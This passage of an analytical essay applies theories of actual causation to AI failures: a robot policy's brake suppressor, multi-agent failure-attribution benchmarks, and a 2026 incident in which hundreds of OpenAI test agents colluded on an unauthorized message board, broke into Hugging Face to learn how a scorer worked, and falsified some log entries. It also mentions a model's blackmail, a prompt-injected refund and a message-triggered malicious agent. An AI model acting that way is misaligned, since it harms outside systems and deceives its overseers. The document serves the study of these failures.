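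Halpern and Hitchcock's general reply is that the equations are objective, even though judgments of actual causation are not. No norm can alter what would have happened under different training. Norms affect only which of the many things the outcome depended on count as its causes. Lewis treated this selection as a separate matter of choosing preferred causes from a complete list. Halpern and Hitchcock build it into the definition of actual causation, partly because one purpose of naming a cause is to identify what to correct. They add that a choice of norms, like a choice of variables, is open to criticism.

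This answer is good when the purpose is repair, because a developer who calls the gap normal still has equations implying that filling it would stop the blackmail. When the purpose is to hold the developer accountable, the answer works only if someone else can contest the norm. Lermen contests one by arguing that even if stories about evil AI were the source, the responsibility would lie with the company that trained on them. The people who wrote the stories mostly had no idea that anyone would use them to train AI systems.

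It also helps if the norm was in place before the failure. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a rule such as "don't cause problems" can't settle what caused a problem, because one has to know the cause to tell who broke the rule. "Train the model so that it doesn't blackmail anyone" has the same defect, which a plan for what the training should contain avoids. Anthropic's system card reports a departure from such a plan. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 were far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, and would try to buy drugs or stolen identities when told to. While investigating, the company found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. This absence was abnormal because Anthropic had planned to include the dataset, unlike thousands of others that were also absent. The company did not think the omission was the sole cause, and the repair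 took several changes to the training.

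## A simulated robot that did not brake: finding causes inside the policy

Blaming a reward or a missing dataset treats the trained policy as a single step between training and behaviour. Engineers sometimes have to look inside the policy, because retraining a large robot policy is expensive and may not remove the fault. If they knew which part of the network had gone wrong, they could try to repair only that part. Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, uses the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to look for the faulty part.

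The paper is about robot foundation models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Researchers can often work out what such a network represents, for example that a person is in view. Ko objects that this is general knowledge about a policy and doesn't identify the cause of a particular accident.

### A brake, a suppressor and a drive

Ko's example is a toy simulation with three hand-written components, not a trained network. A robot starts 2 m from a person and moves towards them at 1 m/s. It fails if it comes within 0.3 m of the person during a run of 5 seconds, which the simulator calculates in steps of 0.1 s. The components are:

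- a hazard signal, h, which is 1 when a person is in view and triggers braking
- a suppressor, s, between 0 and 1, which blocks the braking while the robot has a task to do
- a drive, g, which speeds the robot up whenever it falls below its target of 1 m/s

Together they set the robot's acceleration:

acceleration = −2 × h × (1 − s) + g

g = 4 × max(0, 1 − speed)

In the incident, h and s are both 1, so the braking term is 0. The robot never slows down, the drive stays at 0, and the robot covers the 1.7 m to the safety limit in 1.7 s.

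To test whether the suppressor caused this, an investigator can first set s to 0 for a single step. The robot brakes and slows to 0.8 m/s. The drive then recovers two-fifths of the lost speed in each later step, so the robot falls only about 5 cm behind and reaches the limit one step later, at 1.8 s.

With s at 0 for the whole run, the robot slows until the braking and the drive cancel out:

2 = 4 × (1 − speed)

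This happens at 0.5 m/s, and the robot still reaches the limit, at 3.3 s. The suppressor is therefore not a but-for cause.

The last test sets s to 0 throughout and also freezes the drive at 0, its actual value in the incident. With nothing to counter the braking, the robot stops within half a second, after travelling about a quarter of a metre. The failure depends on the suppressor under this contingency, so the suppressor was an actual cause. Its degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the test changes one variable and freezes one other. The suppressor corresponds to Suzy's throw, and the idle drive corresponds to Billy's stone, which hit nothing. The drive was not a cause, because it can only push the robot forwards. The hazard signal was not a cause either, because the suppressor cancelled it.

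The figure of 1/2 depends on Ko's rule that a component counts once, no matter how many steps the investigator changes or freezes it for. Counting each step separately would make the degree much smaller, because the drive has to stay frozen for many steps.

Ko calls a cause like this a persistent fault, because repairing it alone does not prevent the failure. The repair also has to address the drive. According to the equations, with the suppressor off, either doubling the braking force or halving the strength of the drive's response would reduce the balancing speed to 0.

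### What the usual methods would find

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, can examine a policy in several ways. In probing, they train a simple classifier to read a concept from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. In activation patching, they rerun the network with one activation replaced by its value from another input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example in which a language model continues "The manager" with "is". If patching in a component's activation from "The managers" shifts the model towards "are", that component affects the choice of verb.

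Patching is an intervention in the sense used in theories of actual causation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats a network's computation as a structural causal model and patching as setting one of its variables. The network's weights give investigators the exact equations, which is a great advantage over studying training. The drawback is the computation required, since every layer and position tested needs another full pass through the network (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026).

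Applied to the toy robot, the methods give conflicting answers:

| What the investigator does | What happens | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Probes for the hazard signal | The signal is present | The robot "saw" the person, but its failure to brake is unexplained |
| Masks the person in the camera image | Nothing changes | Seeing the person made no difference |
| Patches s for one step and reads the next action | Full braking | The suppressor matters |
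| Patches s for one step and follows the run | Breach at 1.8 s | The suppressor is not a cause |
| Patches s throughout | Breach at 3.3 s | The suppressor is not a cause |
| Patches s throughout and freezes the drive | No breach | The suppressor is a cause, with degree 1/2 |

Steering, in which researchers push an activation in a chosen direction, also fails, because s would have to be −1 to stop the robot against the drive, and that is outside its range.

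Ko blames the conflict on badly posed questions and sets four conditions for a well-posed one:

- The investigator may change a component at any time step. A fault can build up over many steps, and the robot may undo a change that lasts for only one.
- The new value must be one that some history of observations could produce. Otherwise the change might prevent the failure merely by making the network malfunction.
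- The investigator must search for the contingency in each incident. A choice made in advance, such as freezing nothing, can hide a cause that has a backup.
- The outcome must be the failure itself, read from the whole run. In the one-step test, the robot's next action changed dramatically and the breach still happened.

The second condition also keeps the list of causes from growing too long. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot pushing a block across a table in a room full of objects. Under the usual definitions, every object in the room is a cause of the block's movement, since any of them could have been in the way. Likewise, if investigators could set a network's components to any value, they could probably change the robot's path by altering almost any one of them. The paper proposes a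 different remedy, excluding a variable if the outcome does not depend on it within the set of states that includes the actual one.

Ko reviews six families of methods and finds that none meets all four conditions, but at least one experiment comes closer than that review suggests. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a robot policy's activations during one task, fed them back in at every step while the robot faced another, and observed the whole run. A physical arm carried out the recorded task instead of the requested one in 44 of 52 runs with this patch and in none of 49 runs without it. When the researchers moved the recorded task's object by 10–15 cm, the patched arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, so the patched activations apparently specified a place rather than an object. This experiment meets the first and fourth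 conditions, but the activations came from a different scene and the researchers did not search for contingencies.

### Networks that compensate for damage

Trained networks have backups too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between words, another layer compensated. Mueller classifies such self-repair as preemption.

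Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the effect by freezing the parts that compensate, as Ko froze the drive. They gave language models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They then disabled some of the attention heads (the units of an attention layer) that retrieve the right name. These heads had directly added about 0.8 to the right name's lead in score over the wrong name.

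In a model with 1 billion parameters, the lead grew by 0.23 after the damage. When the researchers froze the compensating parts at their undamaged values, the lead fell by 0.82. Anyone who had tested the heads without freezing anything would have concluded that they did nothing useful. In a model with 12 billion parameters, the lead fell by 0.58 without freezing and by 1.02 with it, so the larger model repaired less of the damage. These are averages over 2,000 sentences and don't establish the cause in any single case, but they show that a contingency, here the freezing, can reveal a real effect.

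Researchers disagree about what exactly the freezing holds still. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. They think the compensating parts are counterweights that oppose the main component all the time and push less when its signal weakens, rather than backups that switch on. They varied the signal gradually and found a roughly linear response in 68 of the 81 downstream parts they tested, 52 of which were counterweights. Gupta and colleagues found both reduced opposition and extra help from other parts.

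The Halpern–Pearl definition allows freezing either a backup or a counterweight when another component is removed. A frozen backup stays idle, as with the robot's drive, but a frozen counterweight keeps opposing a signal that is no longer there. This could make the removed component look more important than it was.

Robot policies may be redundant as well. Grant and colleagues report that removing a single internal feature had no effect in 28–92% of the combinations of concept and task they tried. They take this as a sign that several features carry the same concept. But some of the removed features may have been irrelevant, and removing one at a time can't distinguish the two explanations.

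### A robot that slows while its drive stays idle

The verdict on Ko's suppressor requires a combination that the policy would never produce, because a robot that has slowed to 0.5 m/s has a drive of 2, not 0. Ko acknowledges this and says that verdicts weaken the more the imagined run differs from the real one. But the second condition covers only the value given to the candidate cause. If the frozen parts also had to behave in a way that some history of observations could produce, the suppressor would not count as a cause.

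The refinements described earlier do not settle whether the suppressor is a cause. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's graded definition, the answer depends on what "normal" means. If it means what the policy usually does, a slow robot with an idle drive is too abnormal to count. If it means what a robot ought to do near a person, braking with the drive off is more normal than the actual run, and the suppressor is a cause again. Lee and Bareinboim's definition does not allow the freeze that Ko relies on, because the drive responds to the change in the suppressor.

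Blaming the suppressor still seems right, because Ko designed the example that way. Investigators of a trained network would have no known answer to check against. Ko proposes testing methods on networks with planted faults whose causes and backups are known, but warns that the planted faults would have to be as realistic as natural ones.

Ko has not tested the approach on a real robot model. Ko also assumes a faithful, deterministic simulator in which investigators can replay the incident. The fourth condition makes this assumption harder to meet, because a small error in simulated friction hardly affects the next action but could change whether the robot stops in time over a whole run.

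### Crashes traced to obstacles

Two 2026 studies computed causes for many individual failures of simulated cars, but both looked for those causes outside the policy. Both concern cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) studied 32 crashes of a car that a neural network steered along a track with obstacles. They treated the network as a black box and searched for the smallest set of obstacles that would reproduce the same crash with all the others removed. They required the same crash because a car that no longer hits one obstacle may hit another.

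On tracks with 15 obstacles, trying every set of the obstacles the car had observed took a median of 1,152 simulated runs. The researchers' shortcut spends 200 runs removing obstacles at random to estimate each one's degree of responsibility. It then adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, and trims the resulting set. This took a median of 399 runs and found equally small sets, typically of three obstacles. On tracks with only six obstacles, the shortcut was slower, taking 237 runs compared with 64 for trying every set.

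The degrees were often tied. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have saved the car, so all five had a degree of 1, although three of them were enough to reproduce the crash. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore considered how far obstacles would have to move. If d is the smallest total shift that changes the outcome and involves a given obstacle, that obstacle's degree is

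1 / (1 + d)

The three obstacles that explained the crash now scored an estimated 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the other two 0.38 and 0.36. In tests on two driving simulators, ranking obstacles this way consistently reduced the number of runs needed to find an explanation. These scores depend on the unit of distance, so they are more useful for ranking obstacles than for comparing crashes.

These results don't show that Ko's method would work on a large network. The cars had at most 15 candidate causes, whereas a robot policy may have millions. The obstacles also don't react to one another, so these models have no equivalent of the drive that an investigator would have to freeze. Elimelech and colleagues note that representing the order of events would make the model deeper and greatly increase the computation needed for explanations.

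### From a faulty component back to its training

The claim that the suppressor caused the breach rests on comparing the actual policy with one in which a single component behaves differently. This comparison does not explain why training would produce a suppressor. Ko's suppressor has no training history. In a trained robot, a suppressor might come from a reward that penalised delays more than near misses, from demonstrations in which nobody stood in the way, or from the learner's own bias. The run that ended in the breach could be identical in all three cases, and the suppressor's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 in each.

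The reward and the data can also have different degrees from the components that training produced. Suppose that, with a penalty for approaching people, training would have produced a policy whose brake worked and whose drive gave way to it. Compared with that alternative, the actual reward was a but-for cause of the breach, with a degree of 1, although the suppressor's degree is 1/2 and the drive's is 0. The reward has a higher degree than either component because changing it would have changed both.

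As with the blackmail, a repair can work without revealing the source of the fault. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FailPatch*, point out that robots usually learn from successful demonstrations, which rarely show what to do once something has started to go wrong. They left a trained policy unchanged and added small modules that correct its internal state just before it chooses its movements. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 49.5% to 60.5%, although the repair was made inside the policy and the weakness they describe was in the training data.

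Finding the source of a component requires a second investigation, of the training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces components of language models to particular training examples and checks the result by changing the data. For robots, *CUPID* (2025) estimates how much each demonstration affects a policy's expected return, but this is an average over runs and does not establish what caused one accident. An investigator could find the faulty component, trace it to some of the data, retrain without that data and replay the accident. No published study appears to have done all of this for a robot's failure.

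The pattern of failures can suggest where to start looking for a cause. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a physical arm that failed in 14 of 22 attempts at a task with a cup, and all 14 failures came from one arrangement of the objects. The developers of such a robot could check whether the demonstrations had included that arrangement before searching the network for a faulty component.

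## Teams of language-model agents: dividing responsibility for one failure

The drive in Ko's robot reacted to the braking and eventually cancelled it out. In a team of agents, each agent's policy responds to the others' actions in the same way, so changing one agent's action also changes what the others do next. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show that both the but-for test and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition give wrong answers in some of these cases. The decision process in the title is a mathematical model in which several agents act over a series of steps, each seeing only part of the situation.

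### The bodyguard and the assassin

In one example, a bodyguard suspects a poisoning and puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. The antidote works only on poison in the same drink. If the bodyguard had put it in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the victim would have died either way. But the Halpern–Pearl definition lets the analyst hold the assassin's choice of wine fixed while moving the antidote to the wine, in which case the victim survives. The bodyguard's choice of drink therefore counts as a cause of the death.

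Ranking situations by normality doesn't help. An assassin who can see the antidote would not normally poison the same drink, so every situation in which the victim survives is less normal than the actual one. Under the definition, nothing then counts as a cause, not even the poisoning.

The but-for test does not count the bodyguard as a cause, which is correct, but it fails in a second example. An assassin has two chances to poison the water, takes the first, and would have taken the second if the water had still been clean. Preventing only the first poisoning would not save the victim, so the test gives a joint cause made up of poisoning the water at the first chance and not poisoning it at the second. Including the second part is absurd, because the assassin passed up the second chance only because the water was already poisoned.

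Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. An action in the set belongs to the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the altered situation, and to the contingency if not. The first poisoning is therefore the cause, and the later restraint is only a contingency. In the bodyguard's case, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the smallest set contains only that action and the bodyguard is not a cause.

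The definition is meant for agents' actions, but it also gives a sensible answer for Ko's robot. In that case, the smallest set contains the suppressor and the drive. The robot would have been moving more slowly, so the drive would have received different information. The suppressor is therefore the cause, and the drive is the contingency. Ko reached the same conclusion, but without a rule that justified holding the drive fixed.

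Determined agents can also get too little responsibility. Alechina and colleagues calculate an agent's degree of responsibility by dividing the number of its actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency. An assassin who would have tried only once gets 1, but one who would have tried again gets 1/2, because the contingency has to block the second attempt, which adds an action to the total. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't count an agent's own actions in the contingency, so both assassins get 1.

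These problems are common, at least in games where players respond to one another. The researchers simulated the card game Goofspiel, with 12 actions per game. In most games, at least two actions counted as parts of causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition even though the player would have had different information in the altered situation. Correcting for this and for the bodyguard problem changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the formula.

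### Asking a judge to name one step

Developers who want to know why a team of language models failed usually ask another language model to read the log. In the *Who&When* benchmark, published in 2025, this "judge" has to name the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best of the original methods named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2%. In the paper's own tests, judges based on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, named the right step in up to 33.7% of the benchmark's 184 logs.

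The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have reversed the failure. This is a but-for test, but a judge that only reads the log has to guess its result. Identifying a single step is also difficult when the failure has several causes. The method in *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raised step accuracy on *Who&When* by up to 8.27%. It selects the error whose correction would reduce the failure most, so it could not choose between two errors that overdetermined the failure.

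*Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from July 2026, bases its labels on interventions. It contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then injecting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes only errors that turned success into failure, so every labelled error is a but-for cause by construction. This excludes errors that were redundant because another error would have caused the failure anyway, so the benchmark can't be used to test how well a judge handles overdetermination. The labelled error also need not be the only cause, since another agent might have been able to catch it.

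Scores on parts of this benchmark are already very high. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated", and tests on 1,750 team runs. But some high scores come from a shortcut. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), small judges trained on the runs of one text-game agent scored 99.7–100%. They had learned to detect where the agent's written reasoning stopped, and their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after that point.

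Restarting the agent at different points in a failed run and measuring how often it succeeds is a direct check on the judges. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for 47 failed runs of a coding agent, with an average of 331 restarts per run. The judges were four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which read the logs and labelled the first mistake in each run. For 66% of the labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the labelled step, and the judges picked the step where it fell most in only 7 of 188 answers. Giving up and starting again at the point chosen from the measurements raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, but doing so at the step a judge had labelled did not raise it.

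The drops in an agent's chance of success can also be used to divide responsibility between steps. If the chance starts at 0.6, then falls to 0.2 at one step and to 0 at a later one, the first step gets two-thirds of the responsibility (0.4/0.6) and the second gets one-third.

However, a step can be a but-for cause even if the chance of success does not fall at that step. Shen and colleagues measure that chance by what the agent itself would do next. If the agent would make the same mistake every time from a given point, its chance of success is already 0 before it makes the mistake, although correcting the mistake by hand might still save the run. The judges may therefore have been right about which step to correct in some runs. The measured drop is a better guide to when an agent should start again.

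### Changing a step and running the rest again

Two other methods intervene on the failed run itself. One, *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to write three corrected versions of each step, then substitutes each version into the run and recomputes the later steps. The step scores 1 if any version turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. *CausalFlow* found a successful repair for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), but it executed the corrected steps only in the programming tasks. For the mathematics, question-answering and medical tasks, a model predicted the outcome.

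A score of 1 shows that someone could have rescued the run at that step, but not that the run went wrong there. If an early mistake leads to a wrong final answer, correcting the last step may be enough to fix the answer. Repair also doesn't require finding the faulty step. On the programming tasks, a method that asked the model to criticize and revise its answer repaired 80.3% of its failures, compared with 41.2% for CausalFlow, though it made larger changes.

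The method in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) has the same agent make the decision again instead of correcting the step, then lets the run continue. It repeats this many times to see how often the bad outcome recurs. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund, decides to obey, and issues the refund in the next step. The method should attribute the failure to the decision, not to the step that carried it out.

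Redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter because a later decision came out differently. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new decision still changes the odds of failure. For failures that need two bad decisions, Shah also calculates Shapley values, which compare runs that keep different sets of the original decisions. In an artificial test with a known answer, two equally important steps got 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step got about 0.

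The table uses an invented case to show what each method would miss. Two agents can approve a payment that should not go through. In the first two rows, both approved it, but each would do so only half the time if asked again. In the last row, the first agent approved it, so the second did nothing. If asked again, the first would approve it half the time, and the second would approve it whenever the first did not. Each cell gives the first agent's figure, then the second's.

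| What the payment needed | CausalFlow score | Shift after redoing the step | Shapley value | Halpern–Pearl degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both approvals | 1, 1 | 3/4, 1/2 | 3/8, 3/8 | 1, 1 |
| Either approval | 0, 0 | 1/4, 0 | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Either, with the second agent as a backup | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/4, −1/4 | 1/2, 0 |

(The CausalFlow column assumes that the second agent decides as it did before unless it is acting as a backup.)

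CausalFlow finds no cause in the last two rows because it changes one step at a time and does not hold later steps fixed. When either approval was enough, Shah's rule assigns blame only to the first agent. The payment was already certain when the second agent decided, so a new decision could not change its probability. Shen and colleagues' shares are also biased towards whichever error came first. In the last row, redoing single steps shows no effect, as in the original case of Suzy and Billy.

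The Shapley values do pick out the first agent in the last row, because some of the comparisons fix the second agent's action as doing nothing, just as the Halpern–Pearl test does. The second agent's value is negative because fixing its action this way makes the payment less likely. But the two values add up to 0, since redoing both decisions would never have stopped the payment, so they can't be read as shares of the blame.

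### Checking what reached the outcome

Du and Chen use the Halpern–Pearl definition directly. In their system, Audita, every agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states the effect it intends. After a failure, Audita first checks whether each message's effect occurred and contributed to the outcome. This rules out messages whose effects never arrived, like Billy's throw. Audita then applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining messages and to required messages that nobody sent, such as an order to halt. It tests each proposed cause by rerunning the incident, and separately reports whether each agent broke a rule it had to follow.

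In the main test, a team of language models solved school mathematics problems. Three solvers worked in parallel, and an aggregator had a declared duty to combine their answers in a certain way. The researchers injected faults into the runs. Nearly all the failures had more than one cause, though the researchers had expected few to. The paper reports the proportion as 95–98% across three sets of runs, but its counts (56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41) give 98%, 91% and 95%. Typically, a solver made an error and the aggregator failed to do what would have stopped it. Each was a but-for cause, meaning that the failure would not have happened without it, so a judge that names only the solver leaves out a cause.

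This proportion depends on the aggregator having a duty to stop the error. Without that duty, its failure to do so would be just one of countless failures to prevent the outcome. Du and Chen also found that in 58.7% of the *Who&When* logs, a verifier or coordinator other than the labelled culprit stayed silent through the decisive error. Those logs cannot be rerun, so nobody can test whether speaking up would have helped.

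Audita's "responsibility error" (the total distance between the degrees of responsibility a method reports and the correct ones) was 0.170, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge. A version that was not given the correct answers to the problems did slightly better, at 0.159. The causal analysis alone scored 0.408, the same as methods that change one step at a time and worse than Shapley values, at 0.223. Most of the improvement over these methods therefore came from checking duties, not from the Halpern–Pearl definition.

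The "correct" degrees also take duties into account, so an agent that was a cause but broke no rule should get 0. By that standard, a purely causal method errs whenever it correctly identifies a blameless cause. The result shows that Audita matches a particular view of negligence. Changing only the standard of duty, with the causal facts held fixed, changed the verdict on who was culpable in 69.8% of cases.

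Audita separates causing a failure from being culpable for it, and an attack on the system shows why. A malicious agent can adopt a policy of doing harm only if a colleague sends it a certain harmless message. That message is then a but-for cause of the harm. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition would also count it as a cause, since changing the message alone would have prevented the harm. In 600 simulated incidents, the innocent agent always had a degree of responsibility of 1 under attacks of this and a related kind, but Audita never found it culpable because it had broken no rule.

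Du and Chen's guarantees hold only if investigators can rerun the whole system exactly, agents influence one another only through the recorded messages, and nobody steals the keys that agents use to sign those messages. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility went undetected. The computing time also doubles with each extra candidate, reaching one second at about eight candidates.

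The first check may miss double prevention, the structure that OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggested. Suppose one agent persuades a supervisor not to halt a machine. Audita can assign blame to the supervisor for not ordering the halt, but no later message cites the agent's advice, so the check would seem to clear the agent.

### Restoring a run exactly

All these reruns work only if investigators can return the system to the state it was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on 24 saved states from a benchmark of tool-use tasks, with tools that failed at random either 5% or 20% of the time. They used a fixed sequence of correct actions in place of a language model and compared what happened after each restoration with the original run. Although the restored copies were identical to the saved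 states and started from the same random seed as the original run, they diverged from it in 9 of the 24 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one.

The saved states did not include the original run's position in its stream of random numbers. A restored copy began the stream again from the start, so its tools failed at different times than in the original run. Once the researchers restored the position too, every copy matched the original.

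Comparing the copies with one another or checking the final grade would not have revealed the problem. Five copies of the same state always agreed because they all began at the same wrong place in the stream, and a copy's final grade never differed from the original run's. Because the grades matched, the practical harm is uncertain, and the researchers did not measure whether such differences would affect a language model's behaviour. They point out that none of *Who&When Pro*, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay reports how often a restored run matched the live one.

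Shen and colleagues rebuilt each state by rerunning the recorded commands, compared the results with the log, and dropped a run at the first mismatch. This left 70 of 94 runs, so their findings do not cover runs whose commands gave different results when rerun.

How exact a replay must be depends on the claim it is meant to support. To estimate an agent's chance of success from a certain point, investigators only need restored runs to behave like the original on average. To say what would have happened in one particular run, they need to reproduce that run's random events.

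Even then, the answer can depend on an assumption that no experiment can check. As with the averages for the coding models, two causal models can predict the same rates and still differ on what would have happened in an individual run. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their simulations use a class of models that rules out one type of counterintuitive answer.

### Seven hundred agents and one break-in

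In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack. It also found that 533 agents had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that over 90% of them quickly joined in.

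Nobody appears to have applied a theory of actual causation to the incident, so what follows is an extrapolation. Suppose that n agents took part and that any k of them would have been enough. Preventing the break-in would mean removing all but k − 1 of them, which is n − k + 1 agents. As in the election with eleven voters, these form a joint cause, and each agent has a degree of responsibility of

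1 / (n − k + 1)

With 700 participants, each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/700 if one agent would have been enough, 1/101 if the attack needed 600, and 1 if it needed all 700. METR's report does not establish how many agents the attack needed, and a record of one successful attack could not establish that number.

The formula also treats the agents as interchangeable, but they were not. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that one agent found a way to get data from Hugging Face and hundreds were using it within hours. If no other agent would have found it, that agent's discovery was a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. If 20 others would have found it later, this is a case of preemption with 20 backups. The analyst has to hold all 20 fixed at not having found it, so the degree falls to 1/21.

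Most of the agents ran on the same model, so their decisions were not independent in the way that voters' decisions are. If that model's policy had been to refuse to attack another company's computers, hundreds of decisions would have changed together. The policy could therefore be a but-for cause of the failure, with a degree of responsibility of 1, even if no single agent was a but-for cause and each agent's degree was small.

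Whether changing the main model's policy alone would have prevented the break-in depends partly on the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which Greenblatt estimates accounted for about 5% of the activity. If that corresponds to 35 of the 700 agents, and 35 were enough to carry out the break-in, then changing the main model's policy alone would not have prevented it. The two policies would then be a joint cause, each with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. As with the goblins, a single variable for "the policy OpenAI trained" is the better choice if one change to training would have altered both models.

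Circumstances outside the policy were probably causes too. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They soon worked out how to produce the answers the tests required, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. METR found that the main motive for the attack was to learn how this scorer worked. According to the report, OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they had. If the tasks had been possible, or if the agents had known there was no check, most of them would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face.

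Outsiders can't easily test any of these alternatives. The investigators could not run the main model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether a different reward would have produced a policy that refused. The incident also violated one of Audita's assumptions, because the agents influenced one another through a channel that was not supposed to exist. Investigators later obtained most of the messages, but about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained entries that agents had falsified, mostly as small tests.

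California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, this allegation is closer to a claim about OpenAI's degree of blame, which depends on what the company knew or should have known before it started the agents.
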